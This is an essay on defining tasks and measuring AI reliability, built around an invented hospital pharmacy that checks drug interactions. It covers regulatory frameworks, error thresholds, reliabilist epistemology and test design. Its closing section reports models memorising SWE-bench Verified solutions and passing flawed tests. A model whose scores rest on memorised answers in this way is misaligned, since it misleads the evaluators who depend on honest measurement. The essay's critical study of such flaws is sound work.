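The closest official relative of a task specification is the "context of use" in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Three other frameworks do similar work under other names:

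| Framework | Name for the context | Status | Who sets the acceptable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI and drugs | Context of use | Draft of January 2025, not binding | The company, in discussion with the FDA |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | Law since August 2024, applying in stages | The provider, who must ensure "appropriate" accuracy if the system is high-risk |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Context, under the heading "Map" | Voluntary; version 1.0 dates from January 2023 | The organisation that uses the framework |
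| J3016, a standard for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International | Operational design domain | Voluntary industry standard | Outside the standard |

The FDA's draft has seven steps. A company defines the question of interest and the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context. The risk depends on the model's influence (how much weight its output carries relative to other evidence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision.

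In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model analyzes images of every vial of an injectable drug to check its fill volume. A wrong volume is serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the risk as medium. These ratings seem a little low, because sampling will catch a batch that is wrong throughout but will usually miss a single underfilled vial, leaving the model as the only check on that vial.

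The FDA marks the document as a draft not for implementation, and the trade publication PharmaVoice has since reported no change in the agency's policies on drug companies' use of AI. The draft contains no numerical limits on error, only a request for stricter criteria where the risk is higher. It would not cover the pharmacy in any case, because the pharmacy's model helps treat patients and does not supply evidence for decisions about approving or making drugs.

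The August 2026 discussion paper is closer to the pharmacy's situation, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria from what they designed the device to do, but that the paper does not discuss how to do this for systems whose outputs vary so much. Lenz suggests that this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk. In September 2026 the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A hospital that wants a language model for this job therefore has no approved product whose specification it could copy.

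Under the EU AI Act, the provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour is likely to produce, such as a pharmacist's question about a dose. This makes it harder for a provider to deny responsibility for every use it did not recommend. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a hospital should check which ones already bind its provider.

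NIST asks organisations to document a system's purposes, users, setting and known limits before they measure its risks. These cover most of the fields in the pharmacy's specification, but NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Automated driving has the most concrete approach, the operational design domain, which lists the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A car that needs no human on standby must be able to bring itself to a safe stop when it leaves its domain. The domain doesn't specify how often the system may fail within those conditions. Language models lack such a natural boundary, because a question outside the task can look much like one inside it. The pharmacy can create a boundary by having its software refuse any name that isn't on the hospital's list, though this helps only if someone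 controls what goes on the list.

All four frameworks work best when somebody has already decided what the system is for. The maker of a general-purpose language model often has not, or has described the purpose so broadly that almost any use fits. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by shifting responsibility, so a hospital that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in 2024, but it describes risks common to many uses and cannot define the purpose of a particular one.

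### Deriving the tolerable error rate

None of these frameworks gives the hospital a number, but it can work one out from two costs. Let c be the cost of checking an answer, L the cost of an error that nobody detects, and p the probability that the answer is wrong. A pharmacist who checks every answer pays c each time. If she checks none, she pays L whenever an answer is wrong, which comes to pL per answer on average. Unchecked reliance is therefore cheaper only when pL < c, or

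p < c/L.

The invented figures for the pharmacy are c = 5 and L = 500, in the same unit, so the tolerable error rate is 5/500, or 1 per cent. Checking 1,000 answers costs 5,000, the same as ten undetected errors, so the pharmacist saves by not checking only if she expects fewer than ten errors.

This calculation assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a fraction d of them, an answer checked by the pharmacist still costs c + (1 − d)pL on average. The threshold rises to c/(dL) because each check prevents less loss, even though the model is no more accurate. If the check catches four errors in five, the threshold is 1.25 per cent.

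L is usually the harder cost to estimate. It is an average over all undetected errors, including those that harm nobody and the few that kill. If the hospital doubles its estimate of L, the tolerable error rate halves. An average also treats one death as equivalent to many minor harms with the same total cost, so a hospital that gives more weight to avoiding rare disasters should set a lower limit. The pharmacy spends the time but the patient suffers the harm, so if the hospital counted only its own losses, L would be too small and the limit too high.

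Each kind of error needs its own limit because some errors do more harm than others. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed interaction, and both kinds of answer take the same effort to check, the tolerable error rate for answers of "interaction" is ten times higher, or 10 per cent.

For "no interaction" answers, p is the share that are wrong. If fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs the pharmacy looks up are dangerous, a program that always returned "no interaction" would meet the limit without detecting any of them. Meeting the limit would then show only that checking every pair costs more than it saves. The specification should therefore also state what share of the dangerous pairs the model has to detect.

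### Stakes and justified belief

The threshold shows how stakes affect what the pharmacist should do, but philosophers disagree about whether stakes also affect what she is justified in believing. The view that they do is called pragmatic encroachment, and its best-known support is a pair of cases about a bank, which Schmidt and Blatt retell. You drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque, see long queues, and remember that the bank also opens on Saturdays. You go home, and the bank does open the next day. If a late deposit would have meant a small fine, it seems natural to say that you knew the bank would be open. If it would have been disastrous, it seems that you did not know and should have checked the opening hours, even though your memory is equally good in both cases.

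Schmidt and Blatt apply this to AI systems. They argue that if pragmatic encroachment is correct, a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. The same success rate could justify a belief in a low-stakes use but not in medical diagnosis. They add that when the stakes are higher, the person who claims the system is reliable needs more elaborate reasons.

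Their opponents, called purists, hold that only evidence and other truth-related factors affect justification. A purist can explain the bank cases with the same arithmetic as the pharmacy's. Suppose your memory of the opening hours has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong and checking costs 5. If a mistake costs 500, the threshold for checking is 1 per cent and you should go home. If a mistake costs 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and you should check, even though the evidence and the probability of error are the same.

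Defenders of encroachment can reply that it sounds odd to say "I know it will be open, but I'd better check", which is easy to explain if knowing something means being entitled to act on it. But their view has the awkward consequence that if a friend promised to cover any loss, you could come to know the bank's opening hours without learning anything about the bank. Keith DeRose, who devised the original bank cases, takes a third position, that what speakers mean by "know" changes when more is at stake for them.

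A related dispute, over what philosophers of science call inductive risk, concerns the people who produce evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because no evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. But Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that values can enter before anyone has a probability to report. In her example, research into whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver. They risked a false alarm if they counted doubtful slides as tumours and a missed danger if they didn't.

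The hospital's testers must also decide whether to count it as an error when the model returns "no significant interaction" for a drug pair with a mild one. Their marking rule affects the measured error rate, so it belongs in the specification, next to the question.

The dispute about belief matters less for reliance, because reliance includes acting on an output, and all sides accept that stakes affect how one should act. A purist can even accept Schmidt and Blatt's demand for more elaborate reasons, because further evidence is more valuable when an error would be more serious. The main practical difference is in how an assessor should report results. On Schmidt and Blatt's view, calling a system "reliable" is incomplete without naming the stakes. An assessor can avoid the problem by publishing error rates separately from the consequences of errors, which also lets a hospital facing different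 consequences work out its own threshold.

### Two bad specifications

Suppose the hospital had written only that "the assistant supports pharmacists with medication queries and must be highly accurate." Almost any test seems relevant to such a broad task, so when the supplier presents excellent results on common pairs of adult medicines, nobody is likely to object to buying the model. Some months later, a pharmacist asks about a child's dose and gets a wrong answer. The supplier points out that it never tested doses, and the hospital replies that a dose question is a medication query. The vague wording also makes warnings hard to use. If someone reports that the model makes mistakes about drugs in pregnancy, the hospital cannot tell whether the report concerns its task, and so cannot tell whether its justification for relying on the model has weakened.

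A specification can also be precise but wrong: "The latest version of the model states whether two medicines on the hospital's list interact. At most 1 per cent of its answers may be wrong. A pharmacist reviews every answer."

A model can meet the single limit and still make too many of the more dangerous kind of error. In another invented example, the model gives 1,000 answers in a month. All 500 of its "interaction" answers are right, but eight of its 500 "no interaction" answers are wrong. Its error rate is 0.8 per cent overall, which meets the limit, but 1.6 per cent for "no interaction" answers. At that rate, acting on a "no interaction" answer without a check costs 8 on average, while the check costs 5. The hospital may discover this only when somebody sorts the errors by type.

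Recording the model only as "the latest version" causes trouble when the supplier updates it, because the hospital's test results are then for a version it no longer uses. If errors increase, nobody can easily tell whether the model, the drug database or the patients have changed.

The promised review may be the worst of the three faults, because it makes the other two look harmless. If the pharmacist reviews each answer by looking the pair up in the handbook, she does a full check every time and the model saves her no work. If she only glances at the screen while a queue builds up, she is relying on the answer unchecked, and the model has far more influence than a reader of the specification would expect. Managers may not find out which she does until an investigator asks her after an accident.

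## Choosing which past performance counts

The pharmacy's 1 per cent limit applies to a rate of error, and a rate always belongs to a group of cases. Suppose the model returns "no interaction" for a blood thinner and an antibiotic, and the pharmacist wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. She has these records, all invented:

| Class the answer belongs to | Answers checked | Wrong | Error rate |
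|---|---|---|---|
| Output of any language model on any subject | 100,000 | 12,000 | 12% |
| This model's medical answers | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Its "no interaction" answers | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Its "no interaction" answers about a blood thinner and an antibiotic | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Its "no interaction" answers about this pair | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Her answer belongs to all five classes. She can dispense without a check if she goes by the model's "no interaction" answers in general, but not if she goes by its answers about blood thinners and antibiotics. The rate falls, rises and falls again as the class narrows, so she can't tell from the figures alone which one to use.

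### The generality problem

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and its best-known statement is Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate of their own. A repeatable type of process can have one, but hers belongs to countless types. She is forming a belief by sight, and she is also identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. Since a window pane is solid, she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually do badly. Reliabilists cannot apply their theory to her belief until they specify which type has to be reliable.

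Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, because anyone can pick a convenient type for each case. They compare this to explaining that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, then identifying the suitable horses by looking at the winners. It must also give plausible verdicts, and it must not covertly bring in another theory by using types such as "belief based on adequate evidence".

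Everyday categories fail these conditions. A hasty glance can show that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Sorting beliefs by generality also fails, since most people can recognise a giraffe but easily mistake a crocodile for an alligator. Conee and Feldman also reject appeals to science and to context, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

The pharmacist needs less than they demand of a theory of justification, which has to select the right type for every belief anyone could form. She only needs a class she can defend for one task in one hospital. But their comparison with horses applies to her too, because a supplier that chooses the class after seeing the results can make almost any model look good.

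### Too wide or too narrow

A class that is too wide averages over cases unlike the one at hand. The 12 per cent error rate for all language models includes mistakes about history and arithmetic, which have little to do with drugs. A wide class can also make a model look more reliable than it is on hard cases. The model made only six errors in 1,800 "no interaction" answers outside the combination of blood thinners and antibiotics, and including these easy cases lowers its overall error rate.

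Choosing which past performance counts is harder for general-purpose models. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask how anyone can estimate performance precisely when a model has no clear limits to its use. A single accuracy figure for such a model depends on the mix of questions its testers chose.

A class that is too narrow has almost no data. Two correct answers about this pair mean little, because a model that was wrong half the time would get both right one time in four. Collecting more answers about the pair wouldn't help, because someone would have to find out whether the drugs interact to mark them, and then the pharmacist would no longer need the model. A record is useful only if it extends to cases that nobody has checked, so she has to generalise from a class wider than the pair.

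### Buijsman's local range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over a limited range of cases similar to the present one. Grote and colleagues explain that the range must be large enough to show that the system's success is not accidental.

Buijsman considers a user who sees only an AI system's output and believes it. Nearly every image classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, because many possible images are meaningless static and classifiers also misclassify realistic pictures. When Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated pictures of vehicles, a classifier that did perfectly on typical views got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Yet people surely can gain justified beliefs from such systems in the conditions where they work well. If so, the success rate over all inputs cannot be the one that matters.

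One alternative is to keep counting every case but describe the process more narrowly, as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that most theories sort processes by what happens in the believer's mind, and a user who reads "school bus" on a screen goes through the same mental steps whichever way up the bus was. If a theory instead sorted processes by everything that affects their success, it would, taken to its limit, make every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. For example, adding two numbers to multiply them usually gives the wrong answer but works for 2 × 2, so "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" would count as a perfectly reliable process.

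Peter Graham suggests a different limit, the normal conditions in which a process acquired its function. For an AI system, these might be the conditions in its training data, but developers can leave ordinary cases out of that data. Developers' intentions are no better a guide, since developers may be too ambitious or, as with the language model GPT-3, fail to foresee much of what a system can do. The everyday meaning of "normal" doesn't help either, because a face classifier may work very well for white men and badly for other people, even though both groups have normal faces. Buijsman thinks users can still be justified in relying on the classifier for the group it handles well.

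He also rejects the demand that a process succeed across a wide range of possible worlds. Young birds of some species recognise their parents by beak colour, which works in a nest but not in a laboratory full of painted cardboard.

His own proposal restricts the range to cases with similar inputs and similar content. Cases count as similar in content if the system gave a similar answer or should have. For "no interaction", that includes harmless pairs for which the model raised a false alarm. Including them suits an assessment of the whole system better than a decision about one answer, because a false alarm about one pair is weak evidence about whether "no interaction" is true of another.

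### What makes two cases similar

Similarity is the hardest part of the proposal to pin down. For numerical inputs, Buijsman points to a standard measure, which adds up the differences between two cases after dividing each by the typical spread of that feature:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the two cases' values for feature k, and mₖ is the median distance of that feature's values from their median. If two patients are ten years apart in age and mₖ for age is also ten years, age adds 1 to the distance between them.

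Drug names have no such scale. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, have similar names but quite different effects. Two drugs with similar effects may also differ greatly in how much people have written about them, which could affect a language model's performance more than their chemistry does. Even with a good measure, someone has to decide how close a case must be to count. A tiny range allows the 2 × 2 trick, and a huge one brings back the problem of the overturned buses. Buijsman gives no exact size but insists that the choice must not depend on whether the system succeeds within the range.

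To judge whether past cases are similar to a new one, it helps to ask what connects an output to the facts, as Reynolds (2026) suggests in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. A calibrated instrument and a language model might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The instrument's figure depends on the sample, while the model may produce the figure only because similar numbers are common in such reports. Past success is a better guide to a new case when the outputs in both are connected to the facts in the same way. Reynolds therefore assesses a model together with the records, tools and reviewers that can affect its answer.

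In the pharmacy, this is a reason to separate answers for which the model consulted the drug database from those it produced from training alone, even if the drugs are similar. Reynolds predicts, subject to testing, that access to records will help mainly with tasks that lack it. The pharmacy can still make the distinction, because its software can log each database search.

### Whether a record is enough without an explanation

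Nobody can follow every step a large language model takes to reach an answer. Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that a person does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. One response is to demand transparency, some account of how the system got from input to output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends an alternative, computational reliabilism, which counts an algorithm as reliable if it tends to produce true outputs. People can establish this through "reliability indicators", most of which don't require seeing inside the algorithm.

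Durán groups the indicators into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, validation against real data and the handling of errors. Scientific practice covers the expertise and accepted theories that went into the system. What he calls the social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and trials by the relevant community. For the pharmacy's model, the indicators might be test results, pharmacologists' work on the drug database, and other hospitals' published experience. Durán admits that he has no general method for weighing indicators or settling conflicts between them, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions.

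Durán's main example of why accuracy alone is not enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to separate identity photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. Durán misreads this as being right about 95 per cent of the time. He argues that the network is unreliable despite its score, because nothing in it reflects what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

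This verdict fits awkwardly with Durán's definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that tends to be right, missing theory cannot by itself make an accurate algorithm unreliable. The example better illustrates the problem of reference classes. The algorithm's accuracy was measured on about 1,850 photographs, and without some reason why a face should reveal a criminal conviction, nobody is justified in assuming the same accuracy for other people. Durán also doubts that the result would hold for a larger and more varied collection.

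IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, raises the same difficulty. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to local doctors' best judgement. A Danish hospital therefore could not simply rely on the American record, although disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the recommendations were wrong.

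Grote and colleagues object that some of the indicators depend on a well-ordered practice. A history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence only where people already know what good use looks like, and AI systems often make that uncertain. Lawyers, for example, still disagree about how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk scores. The objection is strong for sentencing but weaker for drug interactions, because pharmacists had handbooks and standards for checking interactions before language models existed. It would be stronger if pharmacists came to defer to the model so much that their approval was no longer independent evidence.

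Schmidt and Blatt hold that an assessment must cover the user as well as the system and become stricter as the ethical stakes rise. They add that most users cannot judge the indicators themselves and so need certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and face public scrutiny. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes a system's main parts, how they work together, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Some transparency is therefore necessary. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise raises the challenge that a system's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability.

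A well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Someone who knows this can see that its record may not extend to a husky photographed in snow. Explanations of how a system works need checking too, since Grote and colleagues report that leading explanation tools can be wrong, can disagree with one another and can be deliberately manipulated. A good record can justify relying on an opaque system for cases like those in the record, and knowing how the system works mostly helps to decide which new cases are like them.

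### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys separately objects to relying on records because he holds that one sufficiently egregious error can make it wrong to call an algorithm reliable, even if such errors are too rare to change its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition system that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then names an innocent person.

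Durán also discusses the real case of an Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small to hold it. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but engineers had not adequately checked it against the new rocket's flight path.

Durán replies that the right response depends on the kind of error. A random error is bad luck and doesn't make the algorithm less reliable. He proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to find out whether an error is random. If independent runs produce the same serious error, the fault is probably systematic.

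For systematic errors, he looks for the indicator that failed:

- An indicator may hold only in some conditions, as when a face-recognition system meets people in masks. Users should then suspend their reliance in the new conditions but need not abandon the system.
- An indicator may be wrong, like the facial traits in the crime example. Users should replace it when a better one becomes available.
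- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on experts to review critical outputs and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment.

The rerun test is the weakest part of this reply. Ordinary software repeats even an isolated error when given the same input. A language model can vary its answers, so a real weakness may not show up in a rerun. If the model gets a pair wrong in one run out of five, a single rerun will miss the error 80 per cent of the time, and ten reruns will all miss it about 11 per cent of the time. Asking about similar pairs would reveal more about how far the fault extends. Durán accepts that reruns are not always possible or sensible, as with Ariane 5, and treats the rocket's failure as a case of a wrong indicator.

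His rule for replacing indicators also faces Beddor's objection to Goldman's account of defeat. As formally stated, the rule depends on whether a person would give up her belief if she used the better indicator, but what she would believe can differ from what she has good reason to believe.

Humphreys's objection combines two effects of a serious error. The first is its cost. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of the model's "no interaction" answers contain ordinary errors costing 500 each, an average of 1 per answer. A check costs 5, so the pharmacist need not check. If one further answer in 2,000 contains an error costing 50,000, the error rate rises only to 0.25 per cent, but the average loss rises to 26 per answer. She should now check every answer, although the model is almost as accurate as before.

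The second effect is on the evidence from past successes. The explosion of Ariane 5 revealed that the earlier successes came from rockets with a different flight path, so it did more than add one failure to the record. An error can do this whether or not it is serious. A harmless wrong answer about an unfamiliar antibiotic might reveal as much about the model as a fatal one, though people are more likely to investigate the fatal one.

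Humphreys is right that a high success rate is not enough to justify relying on a system, but it doesn't follow that one grave error always rules out relying on it. Durán points to BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug proved effective but could harm patients with weak immune systems, which is a reason for caution only about those patients. So narrowing the task can be a reasonable response to a serious error. Durán's reply is less useful for deciding beforehand whether to rely on a system, because most of his conditions apply only after somebody has noticed that something went wrong.

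### A rule for choosing the class

The pharmacist should use the narrowest class with enough data to compare its error rate with the limit, and write down the differences that the class ignores. If a class has too little data, she should widen it by dropping the distinction least likely to affect how the model reaches its answer. If only very wide classes have enough data, she should check the answers until the hospital has collected more data.

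In the opening example, she has too few answers about the exact pair of drugs, so she uses the 200 about a blood thinner and an antibiotic. If the true error rate for those answers were 1 per cent, there would be a less than 2 per cent chance of seeing six or more errors. The record is therefore good evidence that the rate is above the limit, and she should check the answer. The lower error rate for all "no interaction" answers doesn't outweigh this, because most of those answers are about other kinds of drugs.

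The hospital should define its classes before it marks the answers. If it searched 50 combinations of drug families, each with 200 answers and a true error rate of 1 per cent, it could expect about one to look this bad by chance. A supplier could search the same way to find a combination that looked unusually good.

The pharmacist might note beside the 3 per cent figure that the class mixes different antibiotics, patients with healthy and failing kidneys, and answers with and without a database search. Each of these differences could later lead to an undercutting defeater. If someone reports that the model does worse for patients with failing kidneys, she will know from her note that the 3 per cent figure covers both groups of patients and so cannot settle the matter.

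## Testing the system on the task

A pharmacist's records cover only the answers that somebody happened to check, and people may check some kinds of drug pair more often than others. The hospital can correct this with a test if it chooses the cases before it knows how the model does on them. A better reference class would not help, because nobody knows whether the unchecked answers were right.

### Setting up the test

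The cases should be a random sample of the questions the pharmacy will ask. The hospital can draw them from its dispensing records, so that herbal remedies and patients with failing kidneys appear as often as they do in practice. An expert who invents questions will tend to write clear ones about well-known drugs. If the hospital wants a separate rate for a small group such as children, it should draw an extra sample of that group and leave that sample out of the overall rate.

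The specification already contains the error limit, the marking rules and the model's exact version and settings. Before anyone runs the model, the hospital should also fix the number of cases. Two pharmacists then work out the right answer to each question from the handbook and the research literature. They should not see the model's answer first, because it could sway them.

The cases must also be new to the system. Grote and colleagues explain that machine learning researchers usually split their data into a training set, for choosing a model, and a test set, for estimating its accuracy. Using the same data for both tends to overestimate accuracy, so a test set works only once. If the hospital reads through the model's mistakes, rewrites its instructions and runs the same questions again, the second score isn't a fair estimate. The hospital needs new cases for the second test, and each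 case it uses to improve the instructions leaves one fewer for testing.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the model answers n questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

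The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 correct answers in a row, the bound is still about 3 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below the pharmacy's 1 per cent limit takes 299 cases without an error, and about 630 if the model makes two errors:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
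|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% |

The last column is a reason to plan a large test, since a model with half the permitted error rate would fail the shortest test more than three times in four. But the hospital must not extend a disappointing test or repeat it until the model passes. If a supplier submits 14 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and the hospital tests each on 299 fresh questions, there is about an even chance that at least one version will make no mistakes.

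In the invented pharmacy, the hospital marks 1,000 test questions to which the model returned "no interaction", since the 1 per cent limit applies to those answers. Thirty of the answers are wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval for a measured rate r is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n),

which here gives roughly 2 to 4 per cent. The model fails, because even the bottom of the interval is about twice the limit. With 1,000 cases it could have made at most four errors. At a rate of 3 per cent, relying on a "no interaction" answer without a check costs 15 on average, three times as much as the check.

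The pharmacist's own records had shown an error rate of only 0.6 per cent for these answers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. The answers she happened to check were probably to easier questions than the pharmacy usually gets, so the random sample is better evidence.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Suppose the 1,000 questions covered only 200 drug pairs, with five wordings of the question for each pair. A model that misjudges a pair in one wording will often misjudge it in the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as only 333 independent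 ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1 to 5 per cent. If ρ is 1, then 300 correct answers about 60 pairs count as 60 cases, and the upper bound is almost 5 per cent instead of 1.

### Repeating each question

Because a language model's answers can vary, the hospital should ask each question several times. Five answers to one question still count as a single case for the sample size, but they can show whether the model gets that question wrong every time or only sometimes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish a system that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. They propose 12 measures of reliability for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

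One of these is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p̂ of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. Consistency is 1 for a task the agent always or never completes, 0 for one it completes half the time, and 0.36 for one it completes in four runs out of five. An agent that repeats the same mistake every time scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. A small number of runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. If the agent has an even chance of success at a task, its expected consistency over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0.

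Suppose two models each get 3 per cent of the pharmacy's questions wrong. The first always fails on the same 30 questions, so asking it again doesn't help, but the hospital may find that those questions have something in common and exclude them from the task. The second has a 3 per cent chance of error on every question. If its errors in different runs are independent, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 0.3 per cent, which is within the limit. Rabanser's team treats inconsistency as a fault, as safety engineers generally do, but the second model's inconsistency would make it easier to fix.

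Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after some harmless change, such as a rewording, by its accuracy before. This ratio suits a task with many failures better than it suits the pharmacy. If rewording the questions lowers accuracy from 97 to 94 per cent, the ratio is still 0.97, although the number of errors has doubled. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of the overall score, because an average can hide a catastrophic action that happens in one run out of 100.

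In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The hospital therefore should not assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A supplier may offer published benchmark scores instead of waiting for a hospital to run its own test. Even honestly reported scores can be unreliable if the benchmark has faults.

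SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, had several such faults. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three of them reviewed each one. Even so, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

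OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons the company decided in February to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had released itself. Contamination means that a model has seen test items in its training data. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public. To check for this, OpenAI had one model question three others, each from a different company, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the wording for at least some problems.

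The other reason is faulty marking. In an OpenAI audit, engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests checked for repairs to three bugs when the description covered only one. Correct solutions therefore failed. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, it was likely to miss tests that accept a bad repair, and the 59.4 per cent cannot be applied to the other 362 problems.

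Contamination can hide faulty marking. The audit found about 82 faulty problems that the auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 per cent on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, failing only 15 of 500 problems. If that run used the original tests, the model passed at least 67 of the faulty problems. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but exposure to the solutions would explain the result more easily. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

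Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July it published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. A buyer can ask a supplier for the same things. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

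A model that has memorised the answers to the test questions will do better on them than on the drug pairs it is asked about later. A hospital avoids most of this risk by drawing its questions from private records. The model may still have learned from a public handbook that two drugs interact, but this doesn't make the test less valid, because the hospital wants the model to have learned such facts.

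An accurate answer key matters more as the limit gets stricter. If the hospital's key is wrong about one question in 100, a perfect model will appear to make ten errors in 1,000 and fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a way to find questions with faults like this in large benchmarks from the pattern of answers across many models. For example, a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right is worth checking. In nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84 per cent of the questions that the method ranked as most suspect.

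The hospital has only one model, so its pharmacists have to recheck the key themselves. They should look again at the 30 answers they marked wrong and at a random sample of those they marked right, because correcting the first group alone can only raise the score. For the model to pass, the key would have to be wrong on at least 26 of the 30 answers marked wrong.

### Scores that measure something else

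A test whose answer key has no errors can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test construct-valid if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and recommends a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

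In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked software maintainers to review code repairs that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these repairs. The study involved only four maintainers from three of the 12 projects, so it is weak evidence about the exact share, but it is good evidence that a repair can pass the tests without being acceptable.

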